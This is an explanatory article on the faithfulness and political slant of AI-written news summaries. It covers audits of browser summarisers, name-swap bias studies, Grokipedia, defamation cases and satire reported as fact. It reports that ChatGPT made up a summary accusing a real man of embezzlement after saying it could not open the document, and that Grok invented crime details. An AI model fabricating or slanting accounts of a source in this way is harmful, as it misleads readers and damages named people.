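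None of these categories is for added opinion, and GPT-5.5 checked only facts. A few opinions may be among the 37 overinterpretations. In one, the summary reported that a list of books for removal appeared to be based on keywords about gender and diversity "rather than academic merit". Xia and colleagues thought the article implied this criticism, but the summary made it explicit.

### Slant gained and slant lost

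To measure slant, the researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, rate each article and each summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right, then compared the two scores. On average, 30.8% of the slanted articles got a more neutral summary.

The paper gives a figure of 2.6% for the opposite change, in which a neutral article gets a slanted summary. This seems to be the average of two separate rates, one for summaries that leaned left and one for summaries that leaned right. The paper also states that 94.7% of neutral articles got neutral summaries, so 5.3% got slanted ones, about twice the 2.6% figure. Neutral articles were also more common than slanted ones, but nearly four articles still lost some slant for every one that gained it.

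Some topics had higher rates than the average. Among neutral articles about gender and diversity policy, 14% got a left-leaning summary and 3% a right-leaning one. For immigration, the figures were 10% and 2%. Rates also varied by outlet. Of the neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% got right-leaning summaries and 1% left-leaning ones, while summaries of neutral articles from left-leaning outlets almost never leaned right. An outlet's reputation may have influenced the browsers, or they may have detected a slight slant in the articles that GPT-5.2 missed.

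GPT-5.2's labels are the audit's main weakness. The researchers tested them on only 25 articles and their 75 summaries, where the model agreed with a human annotator 80% of the time. Two human annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time, so the model did about as well as a second person would have. But it labelled two-thirds of all the texts in the audit neutral, so a rater who always answered "neutral" would often be right. The model got only 0.47 out of 1 on a stricter score that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Most of its disagreements with the annotator were by a single step, but one step can change a label from "neutral" to "slanted".

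Random errors in the labels would make some articles appear to lose slant and others appear to gain it. If the errors were equally common in articles and summaries, they would roughly cancel out in the totals, so the totals are more reliable than the individual changes. GPT-5.2 labelled 60.8% of the articles neutral, compared with 74.8% of Edge's summaries and 62.7% of Comet's. Edge therefore toned down the news, while Comet made little difference overall.

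A left-to-right scale also misses many of the judgements that the EBU's definition covers. Calling the spread of bird flu "worrying", for example, expresses a point of view, but not an obviously left-wing or right-wing one. The audit's measures of emotion detect such judgements somewhat better. Browsers reduced the anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and added anger to only 2.3% of the others. They reduced fear less often, in 21.2% of the fearful articles, and added it more often, in 11.7% of the others. One summary of an even-handed article about a Democratic primary used words such as "flashpoint" and "conflict". Xia and colleagues read cases in which all three summaries were more fearful or more negative than the article, and concluded that the browsers had mostly condensed existing criticism and dropped the context that softened it.

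### Articles for and against the Republicans

The browsers toned down pro-Republican articles more often than anti-Republican ones. GPT-5.2 also classified each text as favourable, neutral or hostile towards each party. On average, 41.2% of the pro-Republican articles got a less favourable summary, while 22.6% of the anti-Republican articles got a less hostile one. The gap was widest in Edge (53% and 24%), followed by Chrome (40% and 24%) and Comet (31% and 20%). Articles favourable and hostile to the Democrats were toned down at almost the same rate (34.9% and 33.3%).

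Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and suggest an innocent explanation. Favourable articles tend to express their support through emphasis and one-sided quotation, which are easily lost in a short summary. Hostile articles usually make specific criticisms, which a summary has to report. That alone would predict a similar gap for the Democrats. But the researchers also noticed that articles against Republicans tended to be entirely about that criticism, whereas criticism of Democrats was often a side issue in an article praising Republicans, and so easier for a summary to drop.

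This may well explain the results for Chrome and Comet, because the total numbers of pro-Republican and anti-Republican texts fell by almost the same proportion in each browser. Chrome's summaries included 22% fewer pro-Republican texts than the original articles, and 19% fewer anti-Republican ones. For Comet, the figures were 14% and 15%.

Edge's results are harder to excuse, because it produced 44% fewer pro-Republican texts and only 20% fewer anti-Republican ones, although it summarised the same articles as the other two browsers. It usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary", but sometimes used "neutral" instead of "concise". It did this in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of those of pro-Democratic articles. Edge seems to have treated favourable coverage of Republicans as if it needed correcting. The audit can't show why, since the researchers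 had no access to Microsoft's instructions to the model.

These results may not apply to the most partisan websites. Xia and colleagues had planned to include Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but the browsers consistently declined to summarise pages from those sites.

### Why the headline figures differ

| | EBU and BBC | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answering a question, usually from several sources | Condensing one open article |
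| Date of the AI texts | May and June 2025 | February and March 2026 |
| Products | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | Edge (Copilot), Chrome (Gemini), Comet (Perplexity) |
| Raters | Journalists at the broadcasters | Language models and automatic classifiers, with human checks on samples |
| Unit | Whole answers | Sentences for accuracy, whole summaries for slant |
| Standard of accuracy | The facts on the day of the answer | The text of the article |

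The unit counted makes the biggest visible difference. The journalists found at least a minor issue in 81% of answers, and about 74% of the browser summaries had at least one unsupported sentence. The two standards aren't the same, but the figures give little reason to think the studies disagree.

The assistants have a harder task. They have to find their sources and cite them correctly, whereas a browser already has the article open, and sourcing was the largest cause of significant issues. The EBU also measured factual accuracy, while Xia and colleagues measured faithfulness to the source. When ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle in May 2025 that Pope Francis, who had died in April, was the current pope, the journalists counted this as an error. A browser that repeated the claim from a 2024 article would have passed Xia and colleagues' audit.

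A third study helps to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the unit counted. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examined the AI-written answers that appear above Google's ordinary search results. Google builds each answer from several web pages, typically citing about eight, so the task resembles that of the assistants. But the study counted individual claims, and found that the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of 98,020. The pages didn't address 7.0% of the claims, and contradicted or disagreed about the other unsupported ones. Counted by claim, an answer from several sources can therefore look about as reliable as a browser summary. However, the average overview contained 1.4 unsupported claims, and the share of overviews with at least one would have been much higher than 11.0%. The comparison is loose, because more than a third of the overviews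 were about sport and the method tested factual claims but not opinions.

Nine months also separate the two main studies, and the products kept changing. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's answers, before the EBU published its results in October 2025. At the time, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's July 2026 report on an EBU event in Geneva, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still relied on the 2025 figures. Xia and colleagues published their audit in the same month and called for others to repeat it over time.

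These studies don't show how much of the difference is due to better models. Researchers could find out by asking journalists to rate the browser summaries, or by having a language model check the assistants' answers sentence by sentence.

### Is it unfaithful to tone down an article?

Xia and colleagues present the loss of slant mainly as an improvement, but they also caution that a journalist's tone and emphasis can convey how urgent or important something is, and may make the journalist's own bias easier to see. A neutral summary loses some of that, and whether it is also unfaithful depends on how it became neutral.

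Suppose that a newspaper follows the invented story about the late rail line with an editorial. The editor calls the delay a disgrace and blames the minister for ignoring engineers' warnings. Here are four possible summaries:

1. The editor calls the delay a disgrace and blames the minister for ignoring engineers' warnings.
2. The editorial discusses whether the minister is responsible for the delay.
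3. The line will open two years late after engineers warned of problems with the tunnel.
4. The delay is a disgrace, and the minister is to blame.

The first is the best because it reports the editor's whole position without taking a side. The second is literally true, since blaming the minister means discussing the minister's responsibility, but it suggests that the editor left the question open. If "feeble excuses" counts as added opinion because of what it implies, "discusses whether" should count as a distortion for the same reason. Edge's summary of the article defending Trump had a milder form of this fault.

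The third summary contains no loaded words, and each fact in it comes from the editorial. But its readers may be worse off than those of the second, because they don't know it summarizes an opinion piece. The editor chose those facts to support an accusation. Without the accusation, they look like ordinary news, and readers have no reason to wonder what the editor left out. The fourth summary keeps all of the slant without attributing it.

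The audit can't distinguish faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. GPT-5.2 was instructed to ignore viewpoints that a text merely quotes, paraphrases or describes. A model that followed this instruction would label the first three summaries neutral, so they would count as reductions in bias. Only the fourth, which is plainly unfaithful, would count as preserving the slant. The 30.8% of slanted articles that got a more neutral summary must therefore include an unknown number that were summarized faithfully, and some of the other summaries may have stayed slanted because they repeated the author's claims as fact.

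Xia and colleagues cite research that partisan coverage increases polarisation and that negative news drives people away from politics, so a calmer version of the news might do readers good. That is a reason to offer people a different text, but it doesn't make that text an accurate report of the original. A browser could get most of the benefit by writing calm summaries that still tell the reader what the author thinks, including when the author is angry.

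Edge sometimes promises a "neutral summary". This is a step towards openness because readers learn that the browser has chosen the tone, but they still aren't told that the article took a side. The uneven treatment of the parties makes this more serious. One softened summary misleads a reader about one article, but someone who reads the news through Edge would repeatedly see weakened arguments for Republicans alongside criticism of them that had kept most of its force.

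## How summaries portray politicians and other named people

The browsers' uneven treatment of the two American parties is hard to interpret, because articles about Republicans differ from those about Democrats in more than the names, as Xia and colleagues found when they read some of them. A fairer test would give a summariser two versions of an article that differ only in the person named. Researchers make these pairs themselves because newspapers don't print them.

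### Swapping one name for another

The method has four steps:

1. Take a news article that mentions one politician, say Joe Biden, but not another, say Donald Trump.
2. Replace every form of Biden's name with the matching form of Trump's, and change nothing else.
3. Have the same program summarise both versions.
4. Repeat this with thousands of articles and count how the two sets of summaries differ.

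A difference that keeps recurring must come from the name, because nothing else in the articles has changed.

Zhou and Tan (2023) were the first to apply this method to the political bias of summarisers, in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*. They used 157,648 articles that mentioned Trump but not Biden and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump, all from 2020 and 2021. As a check, they also swapped in Barack Obama and George W. Bush. They tested four programs, all older than ChatGPT and now of historical interest. PreSumm copied sentences from the article, while PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet wrote new ones. Zhou and Tan measured how much wording the paired summaries shared, and how often the summaries contained the politician's name, the title "Vice President" and the word "administration".

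All three abstractive programs named Trump less often than they named another president in the same article. They also used "administration" less often in the Trump versions, which Zhou and Tan interpret as portraying Trump as acting alone and other presidents as acting with a government. Most of the programs associated "Vice President" with Biden, even in articles from 2021, when he was president. The summaries differed most when the politician was the main subject of the article.

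One article reported that Snapchat had suspended President Trump's account. When Biden's name replaced Trump's in the article, PEGASUS wrote that "Vice President Joe Biden's Snapchat account has been suspended indefinitely". PEGASUS had added the incorrect title "Vice President" itself.

Leaving politicians out of a summary can help them. ProphetNet summarised an article about a shortage of computer chips without mentioning Trump. When the article named Biden instead, the summary added that his administration's actions against Chinese factories had made the shortage worse. The omission favoured Trump, so Zhou and Tan were right to reject the idea that the programs were "anti-Trump". The paper reports only the direction of each difference and how unlikely it was to be due to chance, so readers have to get the sizes from the published code. With this many articles, even a tiny difference would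 be statistically significant.

### Should the two summaries be identical?

Zhou and Tan raise this question and deliberately leave it open, but the definition of faithfulness partly answers it. If two articles differ only in a name, they support the same sentences apart from that name. Changing the name in a faithful summary of the Biden version therefore produces a faithful summary of the Trump version.

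That argument shows only that the summaries could be identical. Two faithful summaries of one article can include different points, and there is sometimes a reason to choose different points for different people. Suppose a politician in an article praises a tax cut. The remark is routine if she has always supported tax cuts, but it may be the most important sentence in the article if she has always opposed them. Her record isn't in the article, but a summariser who knows it could reasonably use it to decide what to put first.

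Background knowledge is a much weaker excuse for adding claims. "Former vice president" was true of Biden in 2020 and would have helped some readers, but it was never true of Trump, so nobody should expect summaries to keep the title when his name replaces Biden's. Like any other outside fact, the title must be correct and have its own source. It seems best to let the summaries differ in emphasis where the public record justifies it, and to treat any difference in what they attribute to the article as a fault. The pattern with "administration" would be hard to justify this way, since every president has one.

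The method is also flawed because swapping names produces false articles. In one of Zhou and Tan's pairs, Biden becomes the subject of "Biden: The Art of the Deal", and in another he faces a second impeachment trial. Zahraei and colleagues found that current models often weaken or reverse claims that conflict with what they have learned. A current model might therefore tone down the Biden version because it is false, and a researcher could mistake this for sympathy with Biden.

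Invented names avoid some of this trouble and provide a baseline. *Poli-Bias* (2026) applied the swap to countries in international disputes, using 5,600 pairs of prompts and seven language models. All seven treated countries in tension or conflict more unevenly than fictional or uncontested ones, partly because they refused to answer about one side more often than about the other. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 political sentences and had seven models judge whether each sentence was positive or negative about the person. The models were biased in favour of left-wing politicians and against far-right ones, and the bias was stronger in larger models. Replacing the real names with plausible invented ones made the judgements somewhat more reliable. Neither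 study tested summaries, but both suggest that a famous name can change how a model responds to an otherwise identical text.

It is simpler to decide how a summary should portray people without a public record. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, changed the gender of people in news articles and, separately, swapped names associated with Black and white Americans. Neither change had much effect on what seven models selected from the articles, but the content that the models invented showed a significant gender bias. Under the criteria in *HALF* (2025), which reuses 683 of these article pairs to test newer models, an unbiased summary should name the person and avoid introducing unrelated gendered content. A summariser that invented nothing would meet the second requirement, and for this reason Steen and Markert recommend greater faithfulness as a remedy for bias.

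### Summaries with a slant on request

Another way to study a model's politics is to ask it for slanted summaries and see how far it complies. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, took 1,000 news articles, divided evenly between left, centre and right using ratings from AllSides, an American media-bias company. Nine models each summarised every article four times, in about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), with instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then labelled each summary as left, centre or right. The table gives the percentage of summaries that got the intended label, which for a faithful summary was the article's own label.

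| Model | Faithful | Left | Centrist | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6 | 84.5 | 97.4 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9 | 51.9 | 95.2 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5 | 64.4 | 95.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-5 | 43.1 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 60.5 |
| Grok 4 | 44.2 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.8 | 11.8 | 89.4 | 6.8 |

When a model failed to give a summary the requested slant, the summary nearly always came out centrist rather than slanted the opposite way. The models were worse at writing right-leaning summaries than left-leaning ones. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the best at producing the requested slant, especially a right-leaning one. But this measures how well Grok follows an instruction to be partisan. When told to be faithful, it scored about the same as the other models.

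The faithful scores look very poor, since random labels would be right a third of the time, but they may reflect the judge's errors more than faults in the summaries. In another part of the study, the models labelled 12,000 complete articles, and even the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with AllSides on only 48%. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse, and like the other commercial models it chose "centre" too often. The judge would therefore often have mislabelled even a summary that preserved all of an article's slant. Some of the summaries' shift towards the centre is probably real, because the same judge easily recognised Grok's partisan summaries. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

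### Several articles about one event

AI assistants often combine reports from several outlets, which may disagree about the people involved. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, collected 742 articles about 181 events, each covered by at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning outlet. They had 13 openly available models summarise the coverage of each event and used automatic classifiers to score the summaries on five measures of fairness.

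The table compares the largest model in each of three families with a mid-sized one. The number after each name is how many billions of parameters the model has. Parameters are the values a model learns in training.

| Measure | Gemma 3: 12 / 27 | Llama 3: 8 / 70 | Qwen 2.5: 7 / 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences with a neutral tone (higher is better) | 0.489 / 0.452 | 0.441 / 0.417 | 0.411 / 0.533 |
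| Gap between the most and least represented leanings (lower is better) | 0.481 / 0.578 | 0.590 / 0.613 | 0.553 / 0.496 |
| Distance from the articles' own political mix (lower is better) | 0.540 / 0.517 | 0.413 / 0.420 | 0.470 / 0.589 |
| Share of the articles' named entities kept (higher is better) | 0.103 / 0.091 | 0.082 / 0.067 | 0.093 / 0.080 |
| Change in tone towards the main named entities (lower is better) | 0.287 / 0.296 | 0.287 / 0.309 | 0.282 / 0.297 |

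The mid-sized model did better in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Many of the gaps are small, and the paper's definition of "mid-sized" is loose, since it covers Llama's 3-billion-parameter model in one comparison and the 8-billion-parameter model in another. The results are good evidence that a larger model isn't reliably fairer, but weaker evidence that mid-sized models are best.

The last two measures matter most for people in the news. The summaries kept only 7% to 10% of named entities (people, places and organisations), so they left out most of the people in the articles. Huang and colleagues measured tone by comparing how positively or negatively the articles and the summary portrayed the two entities that appeared most often in both. This comes closer to measuring faithfulness than counting neutral sentences does, because it compares the summary with the articles.

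Tone towards named entities was also the hardest to improve. Huang and colleagues tried four prompts that asked for fairness, including one with step-by-step instructions and one that listed each publisher's political leaning. The prompts changed the political balance of the summaries but barely changed their tone towards entities. They also made the summaries mention fewer of the entities.

Huang and colleagues' findings on the political centre seem to contradict those of Kennedy and colleagues. When the articles represented the three leanings equally, centrist content made up only 4% to 22% of the summaries, compared with 33% for an even balance. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Kennedy and colleagues found that it and the other open models struggled to write right-leaning summaries even on request, yet Huang and colleagues classed 54% of its output as right-leaning without any such request.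 The studies used different tasks and different classifiers. A result that depends this much on who does the labelling can't yet support a general claim about which way summaries lean.

### Grokipedia's politicians

xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Its articles are usually longer than Wikipedia's, so they aren't summaries, but many rework a Wikipedia article that readers can check them against. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of the first 885,000 articles with their Wikipedia equivalents. Of these, 56% carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some of the others copied Wikipedia without acknowledgement, and one, about an Indian power station, reproduced the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

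Articles with the notice averaged 0.90 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1, and those without it averaged 0.77. Articles on members of the US Congress and the British parliament averaged below 0.8, so Grok had rewritten them more than most. Triedman and Mantzarlis read two articles that differed greatly from their Wikipedia versions, on the British prime minister Keir Starmer and the American congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, and found that Grokipedia gave more prominence to controversies. The introduction to Jayapal's article, for instance, mentions a backlash after she called Israel a "racist state". Two articles chosen for their dissimilarity can't establish a pattern. Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the organisation behind Wikipedia, although he did this research independently.

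*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) makes a much larger comparison, covering 1,614 American politicians. The researchers used a classifier to estimate, for each sentence, how likely its author was to support conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of the Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. The figure for Democrats was 53%, and their average shift was close to zero. Politicians with more conservative voting records in Congress had biographies whose apparent authors were also more conservative, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' differences instead of favouring one party, possibly because Grok writes about each politician in the voice of their supporters. They detected no extra help for Republicans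 whose campaigns had benefited from Musk's money.

Koch and Posztos's main example is a sentence about Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio. Wikipedia reports that he signed a bill prohibiting abortion after the detection of a fetal heartbeat. Grokipedia's sentence reports the same thing but begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that a conservative supporter had written the sentence near 1 for Grokipedia's version and near 0 for Wikipedia's. But the added phrase is mostly a checkable claim about DeWine's record, worded in the vocabulary of his own side. It would be an added opinion only if it expressed a judgement that Grok's sources lacked. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing someone who has taken one.

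In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked four language models to rate articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world, from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. All four rated Grokipedia less neutral on average. The gap was smallest in Grok's ratings (0.42 for Grokipedia against 0.38 for Wikipedia, where 0 is neutral and 2 is the maximum). Grokipedia was more favourable than Wikipedia to politicians on the economic right, and less favourable to supporters of LGBT equality. The ratings varied widely between models, with Claude rating 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%. The models rated each article without its sources, so the ratings can't show which encyclopedia reports its sources more faithfully.

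### Insults, accusations and the law

Suppose one summary calls a minister's excuses "feeble" and another accuses the minister of taking bribes, and neither claim is in the source. Both summaries are unfaithful, but the law treats them differently. Defamation law protects people against false statements that damage their reputation, so it applies only to claims that can be true or false. A court could use bank records to find out whether the minister took a bribe, but no record could settle whether the excuses were feeble. If courts punished people for such judgements, it would be risky to review a film or criticise a government.

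An American judge applied this rule in January 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Defeats Texas Defamation Claims in Email Integrity Attack* (2026). She ruled that AT&T's statements about another telecoms company were opinions because they were "not objectively verifiable". Readers might not expect that result, since the dispute was over AT&T's accusations of illegal kickbacks. An opinion credited to the wrong source is also partly a factual claim. For example, anyone can check whether RTBF called the method "simplistic", even though the word itself expresses an opinion.

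The best-known case about a false AI summary is *Walters v. OpenAI*. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, wanted a summary of a legal complaint in a case involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a law firm's account of the case, he gave ChatGPT a link, and it replied that it couldn't open documents on the internet. After he tried repeatedly, it made up a summary. ChatGPT wrote that the complaint accused Mark Walters, whom it identified as the foundation's treasurer, of embezzlement. Walters was actually a radio host, and the real complaint did not accuse him of anything.

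Walters sued, and on 19 May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first of its kind. The accusation of embezzlement was a factual claim, not an opinion, but the judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have believed it. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings, knew that ChatGPT made things up, and discovered the error within 90 minutes. The judge also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent or had acted with "actual malice", which in American law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. Knowing that a product can make mistakes wasn't enough, because a developer would then be liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

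The ruling may not help AI companies much when readers do believe a summary. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, called the case so weak that it offered only limited guidance. But it warned that if disclaimers are always a sufficient defence, there is little point in bringing such cases.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in March 2025 over AI-generated statements that the state's attorney general was suing the company. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, the government had never sued it, and former customers said they had cancelled contracts after reading about the supposed case. The complaint alleges that the pages Google cited contained no such claim. If the company can prove its facts, they are stronger than those in Walters's case, because it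 claims to have lost business and its readers, unlike Riehl, apparently believed what they read.

In July 2026, Google also failed to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The judge's decision requires Google to answer the claim but doesn't establish that it defamed him.

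People who searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, got an AI Overview that described the company as "known for dubious business practices". *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* explains that the AI had confused the publishers with other firms. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable and ordered it to stop, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*.

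Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Richard Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the court rejected this defence because the overview was a self-contained statement and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The overview had also organised material from several websites under headings that none of them used, so it was more than a list of links. The Munich court's view of the reader is very different from the one in *Walters*, although the Georgia judge was considering one well-informed journalist rather than the public. The German order is a temporary injunction, and Google said it would appeal.

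The Munich case also shows why the wording of an accusation needs careful reading. "Dubious" on its own is a value judgement, like "feeble". But "known for" implies that other people have complained, and the overview went on to list subscription traps and content that stayed locked after customers had paid. Those are claims about what a company did, and a court can check whether they are true.

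## Parody reported as fact, and summaries written as parody

In most of these legal disputes, the AI had apparently invented something or confused one company with another. A summary can also mislead people by accurately repeating a joke. In 2024 Google's search engine recommended eating rocks, repeating advice from an article in *The Onion*, an American satirical newspaper.

### Parody, satire and the implied author

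Parody imitates a form or voice for comic effect, and it can do so without criticising anyone, as in a weather forecast for a teenager's bedroom. Satire uses humour to criticise, with or without imitation, so a comedian who uses her own voice to mock a minister is a satirist but not a parodist. Satirical news, such as *The Onion* or Australia's *Betoota Advocate*, is both parody and satire because it imitates news reports to make fun of politicians, companies and everyday behaviour.

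In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) analyse satirical news using the literary critic Wayne Booth's concepts of the narrator, the voice that tells the story, and the implied author, the set of values that the text as a whole conveys. The two agree in an ordinary news report, but in satirical news the narrator is usually a reporter who describes something absurd with a straight face, and readers have to work out what the author really thinks. In one Betoota article, companies that display rainbows every year are unwilling to rescue the Mardi Gras, an LGBTQ+ festival. The narrator treats this as sad sponsorship news, while the implied author accuses the companies of hypocrisy.

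Parody is awkward for the usual definition of faithfulness, which assumes that a text means what its narrator states. A satirical website covering a delayed rail line might report that the transport minister has congratulated the tunnel on "refusing to be rushed", and a summary might repeat this without mentioning that it is satire. The article entails the summary, so a program that checks entailment should pass it. But the writer was accusing the minister of presenting a failure as an achievement, not claiming that the minister had spoken to a tunnel. The summary omits the accusation and makes a false claim about the minister.

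Whether a summary of a parody passes the "according to the source" test depends on whether "the source" means the narrator or the author. It should mean the author, because people read a summary to learn what the author was trying to communicate. For ordinary news, the choice makes no difference.

A faithful summary of satire may have to state something that the text never states. For example, the summary "A satirical article mocks the minister for treating the delay as an achievement" states a criticism that the article only implies. In a summary of a plain news report, the same criticism would be an added opinion.

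A summariser who explains a joke may explain it wrongly. For Gupta and colleagues, three people scored one model's explanations of Betoota articles. They agreed well on whether the explanations identified the real target of the satire (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only moderately on whether they correctly identified what the implied author believed (0.49). A cautious summariser can therefore write "In a satirical article, the minister congratulates the tunnel" and leave the interpretation to the reader. This leaves out the point of the piece but makes clear that the event didn't happen.

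### Satire reported as fact

When people asked how many rocks they should eat, Google's AI Overviews recommended at least one small rock a day. PC Gamer identified *The Onion* as the source. In its blog post *AI Overviews*, Google blamed a "data void", a subject on which the web has little good information. Practically nobody had asked the question before screenshots of the answer spread, and hardly any websites discussed it seriously. But a geological software company had republished the satirical article on its site. According to Google, the overview "faithfully linked" to one of the few pages on the subject.

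"Faithfully" is correct if it means only that the page contained the advice. The republication also removed a clue, because an article is easier to recognise as satire on *The Onion*'s own website than on a geology company's. Google acknowledged that other overviews had used sarcastic forum posts, including one that suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza. It also warned that many of the screenshots circulating that week were fake.

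Google made more than a dozen technical changes, including limiting satire and humour in overviews, restricting forum material where it could give misleading advice, and improving its detection of nonsensical questions. These changes treat satire mainly as a bad source. That makes sense for a question about diet, because a satirical article can't answer it, however well the program interprets the article. But it doesn't help someone who wants a summary of the article itself.

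AI assistants made similar mistakes in 2025, when public broadcasters tested them for the EBU. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini cited "Charline Explodes the Facts", a satirical radio segment, and quoted its joke that Musk had "quite an erection in his right arm". Gemini named the segment and Radio France, but didn't mention that it was comedy. It also altered another quotation from the segment, and linked to a British newspaper's video instead of the segment.

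Attributing the joke to Radio France may have made things worse by giving it the authority of a news organisation, although attribution usually protects readers by showing them whose claim they are reading. The broadcaster's evaluator complained that Gemini was conveying false information "using the name of Radio France" without mentioning its humorous origin. A summary of satire has to say that the source is satire as well as name its publisher.

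The same question led Perplexity to cite De Speld, a Dutch satirical news site, in an answer for NOS and NPO, without indicating that the site was satirical. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* classes this as an "inappropriate category of source", not as an error of accuracy. The label fits a factual question about Musk, but it wouldn't fit a request to summarise a De Speld article, because De Speld would then be the right source and the only risk would be misreading it.

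Asked another question by Radio France, about why people hate Tesla, Perplexity answered that arriving in a Tesla at a left-wing family dinner could provoke hostility and even make the owner ashamed. The claim came from a satirical column, which Perplexity presented as ordinary evidence. This may be more worrying because the claim is so believable, and may even be true of some families. A reader has no reason to doubt it, whereas the advice about rocks became famous because it was obviously wrong. The best-known incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often satire gets into summaries. The EBU study doesn't provide a rate either, because its five criteria had no separate category for satire.

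The broadcasters' request for their own material may also have led Gemini and Perplexity to use comedy they would not otherwise have used. Even so, these cases show that a list of trusted publishers isn't enough to keep parody from being reported as fact, because public broadcasters make comedy as well as news, and a geology company can republish *The Onion*.

### Klay Thompson and the bricks

In April 2024 the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in a game in Sacramento. Users of the social network X joked that he had been throwing bricks, which is basketball slang for bad misses. Grok, the xAI chatbot that wrote X's summaries of trending topics, reported that Thompson had been accused of vandalising houses. The story reached fifth place on the site's trending list, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024).

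Grok presented the story as news, though it could pass for satire and Grok is known for its jokes. The fans had used an expression with two meanings, and Grok apparently chose the wrong one. This isn't quite satire reported as fact, because the fans weren't pretending to report a crime. Journalists inferred Grok's mistake by comparing the posts with the story, and the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) writes more cautiously that the story "appeared to be based on a joke".

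The misreading explains the bricks but not the other details in Grok's summary. Engadget's *X’s AI bot is so dumb it can’t tell the difference* reproduces the text, in which the bricks had shattered windows, the authorities were investigating, and the community was "shaken" but unhurt. The Decoder says Grok invented these details. They are typical of a short crime report, which suggests that Grok misunderstood the slang and then filled in the rest of the story. In the terms Maynez and colleagues introduced, the summary both distorted its source and added to it.

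Two other Grok stories from that month are closer to satire reported as fact, because the people posting were joking. After users joked about why the sun had disappeared during a solar eclipse, Grok produced the headline "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok Creates Bizarre Fake News About the Solar Eclipse*. Grok also reported as fact a joke that the mayor of New York would send police into the subway to shoot an earthquake.

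In small print under the Thompson story, X warned that Grok could make mistakes and told readers to verify its output. Basketball fans responded by sarcastically confirming the story. Grok's summaries relied on popular posts, so a warning that provokes more jokes could give it more false material to summarise.

### A summary that speaks as a toaster

The SCP Foundation is an online horror project whose many contributors write files about invented monsters and objects in the style of dry research records. The files create the same difficulty as satirical news because the narrator reports impossible things as fact, though they aren't satire and most are meant to frighten more than amuse. The project's website states clearly that the files are fiction.

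In June 2026, Harrison Dupré reported on the technology site Futurism that Google's AI Overviews had presented at least 20 SCP horror stories as real (*Google’s AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities*). One story, "Ed's Head", is about a dead man's head that crawls across the seabed like a crab. The overview cited "DNA and dental records" linking the head to a named man and directed readers to an "official" document. Another overview described a wasp-like parasite whose venom makes people see it as a fairy.

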